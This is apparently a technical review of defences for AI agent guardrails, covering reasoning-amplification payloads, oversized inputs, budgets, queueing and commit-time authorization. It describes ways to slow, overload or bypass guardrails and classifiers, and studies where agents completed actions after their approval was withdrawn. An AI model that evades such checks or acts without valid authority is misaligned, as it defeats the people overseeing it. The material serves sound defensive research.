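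Similarly, if the check stalls, an office agent could still read the invoice and save a draft, but hold the payment until the check finishes. This works only if someone has correctly decided beforehand which actions can go ahead unchecked, because even reading can do harm when the contents are confidential.

Handing stalled actions to a person brings back the older problem of people approving prompts with little scrutiny, as Anthropic's testers did. The blog post *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier* points out that because Claude Code is fail-closed, an unreliable classifier service would often push its users back to manual approval. An attacker who causes enough timeouts could make such a guardrail send people a stream of these prompts.

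### Whether a better model would help

Zhou and colleagues argue that more capable guardrails do worse, because they follow the planted text more faithfully. Their own data don't support this. In the web experiment they tried one payload on three models:

| Guardrail model | Time amplification | Token amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.83 | 2.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.89 | 4.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.6 | 39.3 |

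GPT-4o-mini, the only one of the three that doesn't reason at length by default, did worst by far. Qwen3.5-9B, the model on which Zhou and colleagues developed the payload, did best. This may be partly because reasoning models already write a lot on harmless input, which keeps their ratios low. The larger comparison of eight models shows no clear trend with capability either. The study doesn't compare stronger and weaker models from the same family on the same payloads, which a proper test would require.

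Qwen3.5-9B had an amplification of 19 to 26 in the larger comparison but less than 3 here. A guardrail's amplification therefore depends on the payload, the guardrail's instructions and the kind of content it reads, so a buyer cannot look up one fixed figure.

A filter in front of the guardrail did not help. Zhou and colleagues ran their payloads through a prompt-injection classifier, which put the probability that they were attacks below 0.001, compared with 1.0 for familiar attacks. The payloads scored low because they are fluent and resemble ordinary safety analysis.

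Another approach is to monitor the model while it writes. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) presents RADAR, which detects excessive or repetitive reasoning from the model's attention patterns and then intervenes. The signs Zhou and colleagues found in looping guardrails suggest this could work. However, RADAR needs access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a closed model don't usually have. It would also have to avoid interrupting a guardrail that is taking a long time over a hard case.

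### What the study implies for commercial agents

Zhou and colleagues did not attack a commercial coding agent, because they couldn't see the output of those agents' guardrails. They suggest the OpenHands result applies more widely, and name Claude Code's auto mode as having the same integrated design. But Claude Code's classifier is a separate model that doesn't receive tool results, as *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page on a personal website, also notes.

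A poisoned README would therefore reach the classifier only if the agent copied the harmful part into an action. Anthropic's two-stage version would also write analysis only if it first flagged that action. These are good reasons to expect a smaller effect, but only a measurement could confirm it. The reviewer in OpenAI's Codex receives relevant tool outputs, so it is more like the guardrails in the study.

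Such a measurement has become more important since June. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, after internal tests and attacks by outside testers. A customer would also need to know the slowest response to a hostile file, which Anthropic's published error rates don't cover.

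## Mid-2026 onward: oversized inputs and limits on size, time and cost

Zhou and colleagues planted short texts that made a guardrail write far too much. A payload can also slow a guardrail down by being large, or by expanding when the guardrail opens it. Size is easier to limit than reasoning, because software can measure it before the slow processing begins. Deciding what to do with an input that exceeds the limit is harder, since legitimate documents are sometimes large too.

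### Where size costs work

Suppose the supplier's invoice arrives as a compressed PDF with a data file attached. The guardrail unpacks both, parses the data, searches the text for forbidden patterns, checks the figures against company policy and gives the text to a language model. Each step has a different worst case and needs a different limit.

DEFLATE, the compression method in most ZIP files and many PDFs, can shrink very repetitive data about a thousandfold, so a 1 MB attachment may expand to 1 GB when decompressed. A limit on upload size doesn't prevent this. The guardrail has to count bytes as they leave the decompressor and stop at a maximum, counting nested archives toward the same total.

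Parsing time usually grows in proportion to the length of the data, but nesting also takes up memory. Many parsers use extra memory for each level of nesting and free it only when that level ends, so a small file with enough levels can exhaust the memory and crash the check. In a fail-open design such as that of Reddy and colleagues, an error in the check lets the action through. The parser therefore needs a limit on nesting depth. Formats such as XML also let a document define a piece of text once and refer to it many times, so the parser needs a limit on the expanded size as well.

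Pattern matching can be far worse. Guardrails often search text with regular expressions, short formulas that describe a pattern. Many programs test the possible ways of matching one after another, and for some patterns each extra character of text doubles the number of ways. At 100 million attempts a second, thirty characters can then take 11 seconds (about a billion attempts) and forty can take three hours (about a trillion). Practical length limits don't help much, but engines such as Google's RE2 avoid the problem by following all the possible matches at once. Their running time grows only in proportion to the length of the text, though they lack a few features. Even without an attacker, in July 2019 one inefficient pattern in Cloudflare's web application firewall, which inspects requests on their way to websites, used up the processing capacity of its servers worldwide and took many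 sites offline for about half an hour.

Some guardrails translate policies into logical constraints. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes an earlier system that runs a constraint solver on every tool call. Fifty yes-or-no conditions have about 10^15 combinations. Solvers usually examine only a small fraction of them, but no known method manages this for every problem, and a problem's size doesn't reliably predict its difficulty. The practical limit is therefore a timeout. A solver that times out returns "unknown", which is neither "allow" nor "block".

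Language model providers charge for each token the model reads. On long inputs, computation grows faster than length, because the model relates each token to all the earlier ones. The limit here is a token count. If a guardrail receives the agent's whole history before each action, its operator also pays for the same document again before every later action.

### Measuring before paying

A limit saves work only if the program applies it before the resource-intensive step. A guardrail that unpacks a whole file before rejecting it as too large has already used the memory, and a token count taken after the model has replied comes too late to prevent the cost. The program should start with the measurements that take little compute and set a time limit on the whole check.

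Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, apply this principle to model calls. All calls pass through a gateway, which works out the most a request could cost before sending it:

*q* = *I* + *O*_max,

where *I* is the number of input tokens (plus a small margin for counting errors) and *O*_max is the maximum number of tokens the model may write. If the remaining budget can't cover *q*, the gateway doesn't send the request. Otherwise it reserves *q*, charges the actual cost afterwards and returns the rest to the budget.

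The gateway makes each reservation in one atomic step, so two simultaneous requests can't both spend the same remaining tokens.

The quote is loose if its maximum output is set high. Chen and colleagues allowed one of their models 16,000 tokens per reply. Zhou and colleagues provoked an analysis of 50,000 characters, or about 12,500 tokens, which would fit under that limit. A guardrail that normally writes a few hundred tokens could work with a far lower maximum.

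### What to do with an oversized input

Web application firewalls have dealt with this decision for years. Amazon's documentation for its firewall, AWS WAF, explains that it inspects only the beginning of a request's body, by default the first 8 or 16 KB depending on the service behind it. For longer requests, the customer chooses one of three settings for each rule:

- "Match" treats an oversized request as if it had matched the rule, so a blocking rule rejects it.
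- "Continue" applies the rule to the part within the limit.
- "No match" treats the request as if the rule had found nothing, so the request gets past that rule uninspected.

ModSecurity, an open-source firewall, offers the first two treatments. It also has separate limits on how deeply JSON, a common data format, can be nested and on how much effort it spends matching a pattern.

If a checker lets oversized inputs through uninspected, anyone who can make a document longer can bypass it. This policy makes sense only if a later check will catch what this one skipped. Rejecting every oversized input delays honest suppliers who send large scans. Setting a separate limit for each kind of data reduces these delays, since a scanned invoice can reasonably take several megabytes, while an invoice number never needs more than a few dozen characters.

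Inspecting only part of a document can be little better than not inspecting it at all when an attacker wrote it, because the attacker decides what lies beyond the limit. A check of the first 16 KB of a 512 KB document covers about 3% of it. Partial inspection is safe if the agent receives only the part that the guardrail inspected, though the agent may then lack something it needs.

*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes an LLM guardrail for customer-service agents that reads the conversation before each action that changes data. To keep its input short, the guardrail cuts any message longer than 1,500 characters to that length, so it can miss text in a message that the agent has read in full. An invoice could easily exceed that limit.

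The gap matters less here than it would in a firewall, because the guardrail also sees the proposed action and the company's policy. Its instructions require it to trust only facts that tool results confirm, so if the omitted text contained the evidence for a payment, the guardrail would probably block the payment by mistake. Kang and colleagues tested three attacks on the guardrail, but all three used short false claims, such as an invented approval from a supervisor, so the tests provide little evidence about long messages. A limit on the size of each message also does not limit the number of messages.

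*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) selects text by relevance instead of position. The guardrail divides all the external text the agent has read into small chunks and retrieves the five most relevant to the proposed action. If the agent has chosen an unexpected tool, the guardrail hides each of these chunks in turn and measures how much the choice depends on it. This measurement takes a lot of compute, but it runs at most five times, however long the documents are.

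Repeated content could defeat it. If a page contains the same malicious instruction twenty times, hiding one copy hardly changes the agent's choice because nineteen remain, so every copy looks harmless. Wang and colleagues therefore merge chunks with nearly the same meaning before retrieving any. Merging also keeps copies of one passage from taking all five places, although differently worded passages might still do so.

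The selection doesn't limit the computation needed for the whole check. ActGuard still has to divide and compare all the text, and the model that makes the final judgement also receives the agent's earlier observations. Like any other guardrail, ActGuard would need a size limit applied before it runs.

### Tool results of 64 to 512 KiB

Chen and colleagues' study, published in November 2026, measured how oversized tool results affect an agent and how much a strict budget helps. It used 127 simulated customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, the test suite that Reddy and colleagues' airline bookings also came from. The attacker could alter what tools returned but not the software that ran the agent. In the main attack, one tool result per task contained 64, 128, 256 or 512 KiB of extra text (a KiB is 1,024 bytes, or about 1,000 characters of English).

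Without a defence, an agent running on Qwen3.8-Flash used an average of 179,400 tokens on a clean task, 285,500 with a 64 KiB payload and 912,800 with a 512 KiB one. The increase is larger than the payload because an agent sends its history to the model again at every step. At four characters per token, 512 KiB is about 131,000 tokens, so the extra 733,000 tokens are equivalent to processing the payload between five and six times. For 64 KiB, the figure is between six and seven. A large document therefore adds roughly its own size in tokens for each model call that follows it, and an LLM guardrail that received the same history would multiply the tokens in the same way. Chen and colleagues did not test such a guardrail, and they report tokens rather than delays.

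Their defence has four parts:

1. Trusted software divides the task into fixed steps in advance and tests for itself whether each step is complete, without relying on the agent's claims.
2. Each step gets one token budget, based on what nearly all harmless training runs needed, plus a margin. Retrying, restarting or renaming the step can't renew it.
3. The gateway enforces the budgets along with other limits: 100 model calls and 400 tool calls per task, 120 seconds per tool call, and 35 minutes in total.
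4. If a step runs out of budget or makes no progress, the software can rebuild the agent's context from verified facts, leave out suspicious content and try again. A task gets at most three such attempts, which share a reserve of 10% of its total budget.

The table gives the results for Qwen3.8-Flash at the highest intensity of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens per task, no defence | Tokens per task, with defence | Tasks completed, without and with defence |
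|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | 76% and 76% |
| One 512 KiB tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 3 points lower with defence |
| Up to four added messages of 128 KiB | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% and 43% |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% and 48% |

The defence works very well against a single large tool result, and the saving was similar, about 74%, with a second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. However, a plain limit on the size of tool results might have achieved much of the saving by itself. The gateway includes such a limit, but the paper doesn't give its value and compares the defence only with an agent that had none of the defences.

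The added messages increased token use surprisingly little. Four of them contain 512 KiB in total, yet the undefended agent used only 95,000 extra tokens, fewer than it would need to read all four once. Chen and colleagues designed this attack to make text persist from one model call to the next, so either many tasks received fewer than four messages or the text mostly didn't persist. Under this attack, the defence reduced token use by 22.5% but also lowered task success by 14 percentage points, or about 18 of 127 tasks.

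On clean tasks, the defence did not lower either agent's overall completion rate. The Qwen agent completed 76% of tasks with or without it, and the DeepSeek agent completed 86% with it and 83% without. Qwen's completion rate rose by 10 points on airline tasks and fell by 5 on retail tasks, but there were only 20 airline tasks and 39 retail tasks, so each difference comes to two tasks. On telecom tasks, Qwen used 9.1% more tokens with the defence and DeepSeek used 4.6% more, so the defence may slightly increase token use there.

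The most useful result for designers is the effect of recovery, the fourth part of the defence. Under the large-result attack, the agent completed 64% of tasks with recovery and only 23% without it, averaged over the four sizes. A strict budget alone turned an attack on the company's bill into a denial of service, because the agent stopped when the money ran out. With recovery, the software removed the payload and gave the agent a fresh start, so most tasks could continue. These fresh starts used only 19% of the reserve.

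### One slow check in a hundred

Budgets limit the cost of each task, but agents that share a guardrail also wait for one another. Queueing theory gives the average wait. Suppose requests arrive at random, independently of one another, and a single guardrail handles them in order. The Pollaczek-Khinchine formula for the mean wait before a check begins is

*W* = *λ* E[*S*²] / (2(1 − *λ* E[*S*])),

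where *λ* is the number of requests per second, *S* is the duration of a check and E means the average. The product *λ* E[*S*] is the share of time for which the guardrail is busy.

The formula squares each check's duration, so a 100-second check counts 10,000 times as much as a 1-second one. A long check delays everyone who arrives while it runs, and more people arrive during a long check than a short one.

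The following numbers are illustrative, not measurements of any product. In each case 0.3 requests arrive per second.

| Checks | Average duration, E[*S*] | Average squared duration, E[*S*²] | Guardrail busy | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All take 1 second | 1.00 s | 1.00 s² | 30% | 0.2 s |
| 99% take 1 second, 1% take 100 seconds | 1.99 s | 100.99 s² | 60% | 38 s |
| The same, but every check stops at 10 seconds | 1.09 s | 1.99 s² | 33% | 0.4 s |

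For the second row, the calculation is 0.3 × 100.99 / (2 × (1 − 0.597)) = 37.6 seconds. One slow check in a hundred has made the average wait about 175 times as long. The guardrail is still idle 40% of the time, so an operator who watched only the average load would see little reason to worry.

The cutoff removes nearly all of the extra wait, but an attacker can still overload the guardrail with enough slow requests. The queue now grows without limit once about 26% of the checks are slow, compared with about 2.4% without the cutoff, so the attacker needs roughly eleven times as many slow requests. The cutoff also has to stop the computation. If the agent stops waiting after ten seconds but the model keeps generating text for another ninety, the guardrail stays busy and the queue is as long as before.

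A ten-second cutoff would be too short for some real guardrails. For actions that their guardrail allowed, Kang and colleagues measured median delays of 7.9 seconds with GPT 5.4, 11.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 19.2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The cutoff would have stopped more than half of those checks with Claude and Gemini. A smaller model, GPT 5.4-mini, reduced the median to 2.6 seconds but blocked fewer forbidden actions. An operator has to set the cutoff from the guardrail's normal range of times, and a wider range lets an attacker delay checks more without reaching the cutoff.

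At these rates, the cutoff stops about 11 checks an hour. Each stopped check still needs a fallback verdict, as the web-shop experiment of June 2026 showed.

### Quotas for each customer

If several companies share the guardrail, one company's slow checks shouldn't delay the others. The usual protection is a quota for each customer. The quota should count seconds of computation or tokens, because a quota on the number of requests would miss this attack. The slow checks in the second row of the table are only 1% of the requests but take half of the guardrail's working time. A customer who sent all of them would be making about 11 requests an hour.

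If ten customers each had a fixed tenth of the guardrail's speed, a one-second check would take ten seconds, even when the other nine customers were idle. A scheduler can instead lend out idle capacity and put whoever has recently used the most at the back of the queue. Customers also must not be able to get a new quota by opening another session or renaming an agent. Chen and colleagues' budgets follow the same rule within a single task.

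A quota protects the other customers but not the one under attack. When a supplier's PDF slows the check, the computation counts against the company that received it, not the supplier. The company would need to set smaller quotas for each document or sender so that one invoice couldn't use up its whole allowance.

### Rules without a language model

A rule-based gate can also limit the cost. Yu and colleagues' NOMOS uses a model once, in advance, to translate a written policy into rules, which ordinary code then applies to each tool call. The code records facts from tool results and the user's own messages, such as whether the user has confirmed a booking, and ignores the agent's claims.

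On τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks, each run five times, NOMOS made no model calls at run time, while an LLM guardrail that Yu and colleagues built to work like Kang and colleagues' made 347 calls. The rules took about three microseconds on average to reach a decision. Runs averaged 21.3 seconds with NOMOS and 37.1 seconds with the LLM guardrail.

The agent completed 47.6% of runs with NOMOS and 47.2% with the LLM guardrail. It succeeded in all five runs on 32% of tasks with NOMOS and 38% with the LLM guardrail. Neither difference is statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the two are equally good. For success in all five runs, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a 6-point advantage for NOMOS to an 18-point advantage for the LLM guardrail. When the LLM guardrail ran on a local model, it scored 16%, significantly worse than NOMOS.

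Rules can also cause a denial of service without an attacker. A shop's instruction was to identify customers before doing anything else, and the model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had been identified. This included the two tools that identify customers, so no conversation could have continued. NOMOS tests for faults of this kind before it uses a rule. With all its tests switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not have worked.

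Kang and colleagues argue that a guardrail needs the dialogue to enforce many policies. Suppose an agent proposes the same booking twice, once before the customer has agreed to it and once after. A guardrail that receives only the proposed call has to give the same verdict both times, so one verdict will be wrong, however much computation it uses. Of the 43 requirements they counted in the airline policy, 29 depend on the conversation or on data from an earlier lookup. When they hid the conversation from their own guardrail, the agent's success on tasks that required a change to a booking fell from 26% to zero.

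The argument is sound, but it applies to fewer rule-based gates than it seems to. By Kang and colleagues' labels, 10 of the 29 requirements depend only on a lookup, which a gate with database access can do. That leaves 19 of 43, or 44%, that depend on the conversation. NOMOS has access to the user's messages and can check for a confirmation, but only crudely. For some actions, it checks whether the user asked for a change by searching their messages for a word such as "update" or "pay". It can't determine whether the insurance covers a customer's reason for cancelling a flight.

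Kang and colleagues compared their guardrail with ToolGuard, which uses code generated in advance and doesn't see the conversation. The table gives the share of airline tasks that succeeded in all four trials.

| Agent's model | No guardrail | ToolGuard | Kang and colleagues' guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

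ToolGuard reduced success on two of the three models because it blocked too many legitimate actions. This is evidence against gates that ignore the conversation, but NOMOS keeps some record of the conversation, and each system did well in its own team's tests. LLM guardrails also block legitimate actions. Kang and colleagues' guardrail once rejected "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" because it was not the single word "yes".

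Rules are weakest when the details an agent needs appear only in a document such as an invoice. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, NOMOS stopped every payment to the attacker's account because it allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or paid before. The same rule blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. A company that asked its agent to pay a new supplier's invoice would have the same problem. Success on harmless banking tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with only 16 tasks the difference could be due to chance. In another group of tasks, success fell by as much as 76 percentage points.

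A system can use both kinds of guardrail, with fixed rules for whatever the database can answer, such as whether the manager has approved the invoice, and an LLM guardrail for questions about what someone meant. An attacker could then overload only the LLM guardrail, which would never receive a payment that the rules had already refused. Kang and colleagues likewise suggest adding fixed rules to their guardrail, along with a fail-closed setting and human review.

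### Sending the remaining cases to a person

A person can decide the cases that neither kind of guardrail finishes, but people are much slower than software and easier to overload. In the queue example, the 10-second cutoff stopped about 11 checks an hour. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each, the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, and by the same formula a case waits about 22 minutes on average before review starts. The reviewer can't keep up with 12 cases an hour, which an attacker could cause by raising the share of slow checks from 1% to just 1.1%.

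The reviewer also can't inspect an oversized payload in five minutes. A 512 KiB text contains nearly 90,000 words, about as many as a novel. The review screen should therefore show the facts the decision depends on, such as the payee, the amount and the approval, and take them from the company's own records, not the document.

Escalation therefore needs a limit too. If one document keeps causing timeouts, the system can hold all the actions that depend on it and present them to the reviewer as a single case, which leaves time to review other users' actions.

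## July to November 2026: version checks at the moment an action takes effect

If a payment waits 22 minutes for a reviewer, the manager has 22 more minutes to withdraw her approval. The service that makes the payment can detect the withdrawal, provided the request includes the version of the approval that the verdict was based on.

### A refusal at version 42

Suppose the company's payment service keeps approvals and payment orders in one database. Each approval has a version number, which the database increases by one each time the approval changes.

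1. At 10:00:00 the guardrail reads the manager's approval of the 900-pound invoice. The approval is valid and at version 41.
2. At 10:00:01 the manager withdraws it, and the version becomes 42.
3. At 10:00:02 the guardrail returns "allow". The agent's program sends the payment request with the condition "only if the approval is still at version 41".
4. The payment service compares 41 with 42 and refuses.

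The guardrail can then run again, read version 42, find no valid approval and block the payment. This method applies optimistic concurrency control to the guardrail's verdict, and it detects the withdrawn approval however long the guardrail takes.

The comparison and the payment have to be one atomic step. If the service reads version 41 and writes the payment order 20 milliseconds later, the manager can withdraw her approval in between, and the payment still goes out. A database can prevent this by taking the condition and the change as one command. It keeps the approval from changing while it compares the version numbers and writes the order. If a withdrawal takes effect before the comparison, the comparison fails; if it takes effect after the order is written, the manager has to cancel the payment.

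Web services have a standard form of this command. A program can add an "If-Match" condition to its request, and the server makes the change only if the item's version tag still matches the one in the request.

### Locks and single-use permits

The guardrail could instead lock the approval before reading it and release the lock after the payment. The approval could not change in between, so the service would never have to refuse the payment because of a change. But if the manager tried to withdraw the approval during that time, the withdrawal would have to wait for the lock and would take effect only after the money had gone.

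Neither method works easily when one service stores approvals and another makes payments, because no single atomic command covers both. Instead, the approval service can issue a single-use permit, a signed message that allows one exact payment before a stated time. The payment service records the permit's serial number in the same atomic step as the payment, so nobody can use the permit twice.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) compared such a permit with simpler defences. Language models prepared a change to a support ticket, and a separate service stored the approvals. The approval then changed while the ticket stayed at version 7. Each result in the table was the same in all 15 runs.

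| Defence | Approval withdrawn before the last check | Approval withdrawn just after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Change applied | Change applied |
| If-Match on the ticket's version | Change applied | Change applied |
| Agent's program checks both services again | Refused | Change applied |
| Second check just before the write, as a separate step | Refused | Change applied |
| Single-use permit | Refused | Refused |

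The outcomes follow from the designs, so the 15 runs mainly confirm that the code works as intended. Every withdrawal in these runs came before the approval service issued the permit, so they don't test the permit's weak point, which is that a later withdrawal has no effect until the permit expires. Santos-Grueiro tested this separately with a simulated clock. A permit issued at tick 10 and valid until tick 12 still worked after a withdrawal at tick 11, and stopped working at tick 13. If each of the two services' clocks can be wrong by up to ε, a permit with lifetime τ can be used for up to τ + 2ε after it is issued.

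A short lifetime limits this risk, but a slow program may not use the permit in time. With 16 workers sharing one client process, the median delay between issue and use was 342 milliseconds, and almost no permit with a 100-millisecond lifetime worked. When each worker had its own process, the delay fell to about 21 milliseconds, and more than 95% of these permits worked as long as each worker changed a different record. With a 300-millisecond lifetime, at least 99.69% worked. These figures suggest that the program should request the permit after any slow LLM check, since a permit requested before the check would need a lifetime of several seconds.

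### Changes that a version check misses

A version check protects only the data that the version covers. In the If-Match row of the table, for example, the ticket's version did not cover the approval. If the payment service checked only the invoice's version, the check would still pass after the manager withdrew her approval.

CONTINUITY, another system that rechecks an approval when the action takes effect, has the opposite omission. When Santos-Grueiro ran it, it detected withdrawn approvals but accepted a permit issued for version 7 of a ticket when the ticket was at version 8. In the invoice example, the manager's approval might still be valid even though the supplier's account number had changed since she gave it.

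Some systems use a hash of the record's contents as its version, so the version returns to its old value if someone changes the record and then changes it back. Suppose the service pays the invoice and marks it "paid". The bank returns the money because of an error, and a clerk resets the invoice to "unpaid". If a delayed copy of the original request now arrives, the hash matches and the company pays again. A counter that only goes up prevents this, unless someone restores the database from a backup that also resets the counter to an earlier value. A single-use permit would still be safe after the restore if the list of used permits survived.

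A correct version is also not enough if the approval doesn't identify the payment. If the manager's approval covers only "a payment, version 41", it could be used for a different payee or a larger sum. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, approvals contained a counter but no description of the action, and the services accepted them for actions that nobody had approved. Adding the whole action to the signed approval took 30 lines of code and stopped all six such attempts.

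Finally, the outside service may offer no conditional write. A bank that accepts only "pay 900 pounds to this account" can't check the payment against the company's approval. The company can put its own payment service in front of the bank and give only that service the bank credentials. The service can then compare the versions and record the payment order in one atomic step, though a short gap remains before the order reaches the bank. Some payment providers also accept a unique number with each request and ignore repeats. This prevents a double payment, but not a payment whose approval has lapsed.

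### Five conditions for one action

Santos-Grueiro combines these requirements under the name commit-time authorization. When an action takes effect, at least one complete justification for it must be valid. A justification can have five parts, shown here for the invoice:

- **Live grant:** the manager has approved the payment and hasn't withdrawn the approval.
- **Current premises:** the facts behind the approval, such as the supplier's bank details, are unchanged.
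- **Ready dependencies:** any step that must come first, such as recording the delivery, is complete.
- **Exact-effect binding:** the approval is for this sum, this account and this invoice.
- **Eligible path:** the agent run that sent the request may still act, because nobody has cancelled it.

Every policy must require the grant and the binding. The company decides which of the others apply.

A program must check all the conditions against the same justification. Suppose the manager gave approval 3 for version 7 of the invoice and approval 4 for version 8. The invoice is now at version 8, and she has withdrawn approval 4, but approval 3 is still live. A program that checked each condition separately could find that approval 3 is live and that approval 4 matches the current version. Both checks would pass, although no live approval covers version 8.

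A second complete approval, however, is enough to allow the action. If the manager withdraws her approval but the finance director has approved the same payment, it can still go ahead. This is a change from the July abstract of *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, which required the evidence that originally led to the action to remain valid.

CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's implementation, is a rule-based gate that checks the available justifications in order. It tests whether each one has all the required parts, whether the right services signed them, and whether they are still current and match the exact action. If one passes, CommitGate forwards the request. The service then either repeats the selection in the same atomic step as the write or uses up a single-use permit, so CommitGate's early check can be out of date without causing harm.

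In a test on three services, each defence received 12 requests that it should have allowed and 12 that it should have refused. Every defence allowed the 12 it should have. Checking the resource again before the write also allowed nine of the 12 that should have been refused. Neither an atomic check of every condition inside the service nor CommitGate in front of the same service allowed any of those 12.

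CommitGate thus added no safety where the service already did all the checking, though it distinguished missing evidence from outdated evidence, which helps whoever has to fix the request. CommitGate matters more when a service can do only part of the checking. In a test with Git, a system for storing versions of code, the repository compared versions atomically, and CommitGate checked the signatures and the other conditions.

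The extra time is negligible compared with the time an LLM check takes. The whole sequence, including issuing and using a permit, took a median of about 47 to 57 milliseconds, and CommitGate accounted for less than one millisecond of that.

### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro also proved properties of the design with Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs mechanically. The central result is that every recorded action had a complete, valid justification at the moment it took effect. It holds in a model where:

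- Every change goes through the protected service. This is Anderson's "always invoked" condition, and an agent with its own copy of the bank credentials would break it.
- The service checks and writes in one atomic step.
- The policy names everything that matters. If nobody thought to include the supplier's bank details, the service will correctly enforce an inadequate policy.

For permits, the proofs also assume a limit on how much the clocks can differ. The result about mixed approvals assumes honest approval services, unique identifiers and version numbers that never return to an earlier value.

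The proofs apply to a model and don't cover the Python programs that implement it, recovery after a crash, or policy changes during operation. The tests give some evidence about the programs, but W. Shu, who proposed a rival design called BSC-R, reported an invalid-commit rate of 44.5% for a reimplementation of the system. Santos-Grueiro replies that the reimplementation used a different policy and service, and that Shu's tests included requirements that commit-time authorization doesn't make. These differences may explain the result, but the original system still has no favourable independent test.

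### Seventeen flaws in three products

To find out whether real products have these problems, Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about flaws that vendors had already fixed. In each case, a product performed an action that a user's approval or an operator's policy didn't cover. Two of the advisories are about Cursor, two are about Claude Code, and 13 are about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands on its owner's machines.

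In five of them, the approval stayed valid after the facts it depended on had changed. One is the Cursor flaw of July 2025 that Charikov and colleagues found, in which an approved name kept working after its command changed. OpenClaw had a similar flaw. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw's system.run approvals did not bind mutable script operands* (2026), after a user approved a command that ran a script, someone could rewrite the script before OpenClaw ran it, without changing the text of the approved command.

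OpenClaw's developers released the complete fix on 9 March 2026. OpenClaw now records the script's contents at approval and refuses to run the script if they have changed. A first attempt two days earlier had covered shell scripts and a few other kinds, but missed scripts for Bun and Deno, two programs that run JavaScript. Binding an approval to its exact effect is hard because the developers have to find every file that can alter the effect. A short gap may also remain between OpenClaw's check and the moment when the program that runs the script opens it.

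The second OpenClaw example needs no change to any file. OpenClaw can queue a command for a machine that is not ready to receive it. GitHub's *OpenClaw may have stale policy enforcement for queued node actions* (2026) reports that if the operator tightened the rules while a command was waiting, OpenClaw still delivered it under the old rules. Version 2026.3.22 checks the command against the current rules at delivery. Santos-Grueiro points out that the machine carries out the command after delivery, so the fix shortens the race window but does not close it.

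In the other 12 advisories, the product did something the approval had never covered, and nothing changed between approval and action. For example, OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, explains that an approval to run a command on one machine also worked on another machine controlled by the same operator. When a user chose a plugin at a fixed revision, Claude Code could instead load the latest code from a branch of the same name.

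A version check would not have helped with any of these 12, since every version was current. Preventing them required an approval that named the exact command, machine or revision. This suggests that developers who add version numbers to a vague approval may be fixing the less common problem. The sample can't show how much less common it is, because three-quarters of the flaws come from one product, and Santos-Grueiro selected and classified them.

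LangChain, a widely used library for building agents, also has this gap by design. It can pause for a person to approve an action, but when the run resumes, it carries out the action without checking whether anything has changed. In 23 test runs in which the approval or the ticket changed during the pause, all 28 attempted changes went through without valid authority, while none did with CommitGate and a protected service.

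### Whether the agent notices

Version checks might be unnecessary if the agent noticed the change itself. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks, instructing them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through each task, the data's owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. In some runs the agent received no signal. In others it received a plain notice or had a tool to check the current status. The table counts runs in which the agent completed the task without valid authority when the service had no protection.

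| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The totals for Fable are lower because Anthropic's service declined to answer many of its requests, treating them as possible cyber misuse.

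The first column makes the models look more careless than they were. In 22 of the 36 runs, nothing the agent could read showed the change, so completing the task always counted as unauthorised. In the other 14, the agent could have discovered the change by rereading the record. GPT still went ahead in eight of those 14 runs, Sonnet in nine, Qwen in 11 and Gemma in 13. Fable answered 11 of them and went ahead in six.

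The other columns show that the stronger models obey a notice but don't reliably look for one. GPT used the status tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet in only 12. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice happened because it had sent the final change together with the preparatory step, before the notice could arrive.

Even a model that always checked the version before acting could check a second too early and miss a change. Notifying the agent of changes is still worthwhile, because it saves the agent from preparing an action that the service will refuse.

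Ordinary benchmarks can hide the problem. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service suite in the previous section, and withdrew it just before the agent's first change. Without protection, four of the models still completed every run. The benchmark's official scorer gave those runs full marks because it compares only the final state of the database.

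### What agents do after a refusal

An agent whose action is refused may stop, repeat the request or look for another way to finish. In the 18-task study, 42 of the 108 changes with protection left the agent a permitted way to finish the task, such as reading the new version and preparing the action again. GPT completed the task in 30 of these 42 cases, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Fable completed it in all 29 cases that it answered.

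In a coding test, GPT, Fable and Sonnet had to fix a bug and publish the result to a production site, but the owner withdrew permission for production without telling them. The instructions allowed them to publish to a separate test site if they lost that permission. When the service checked for approval and rejected the first attempt, the agents published to the test site in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. Without the approval check, they published to production in all 12 runs.

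### Blocking every payment by changing the record

As with any optimistic concurrency control, an attacker who keeps changing the record can block the payment indefinitely. The company also pays for another check after each refusal, and that check may cost far more than the edit that caused the refusal.

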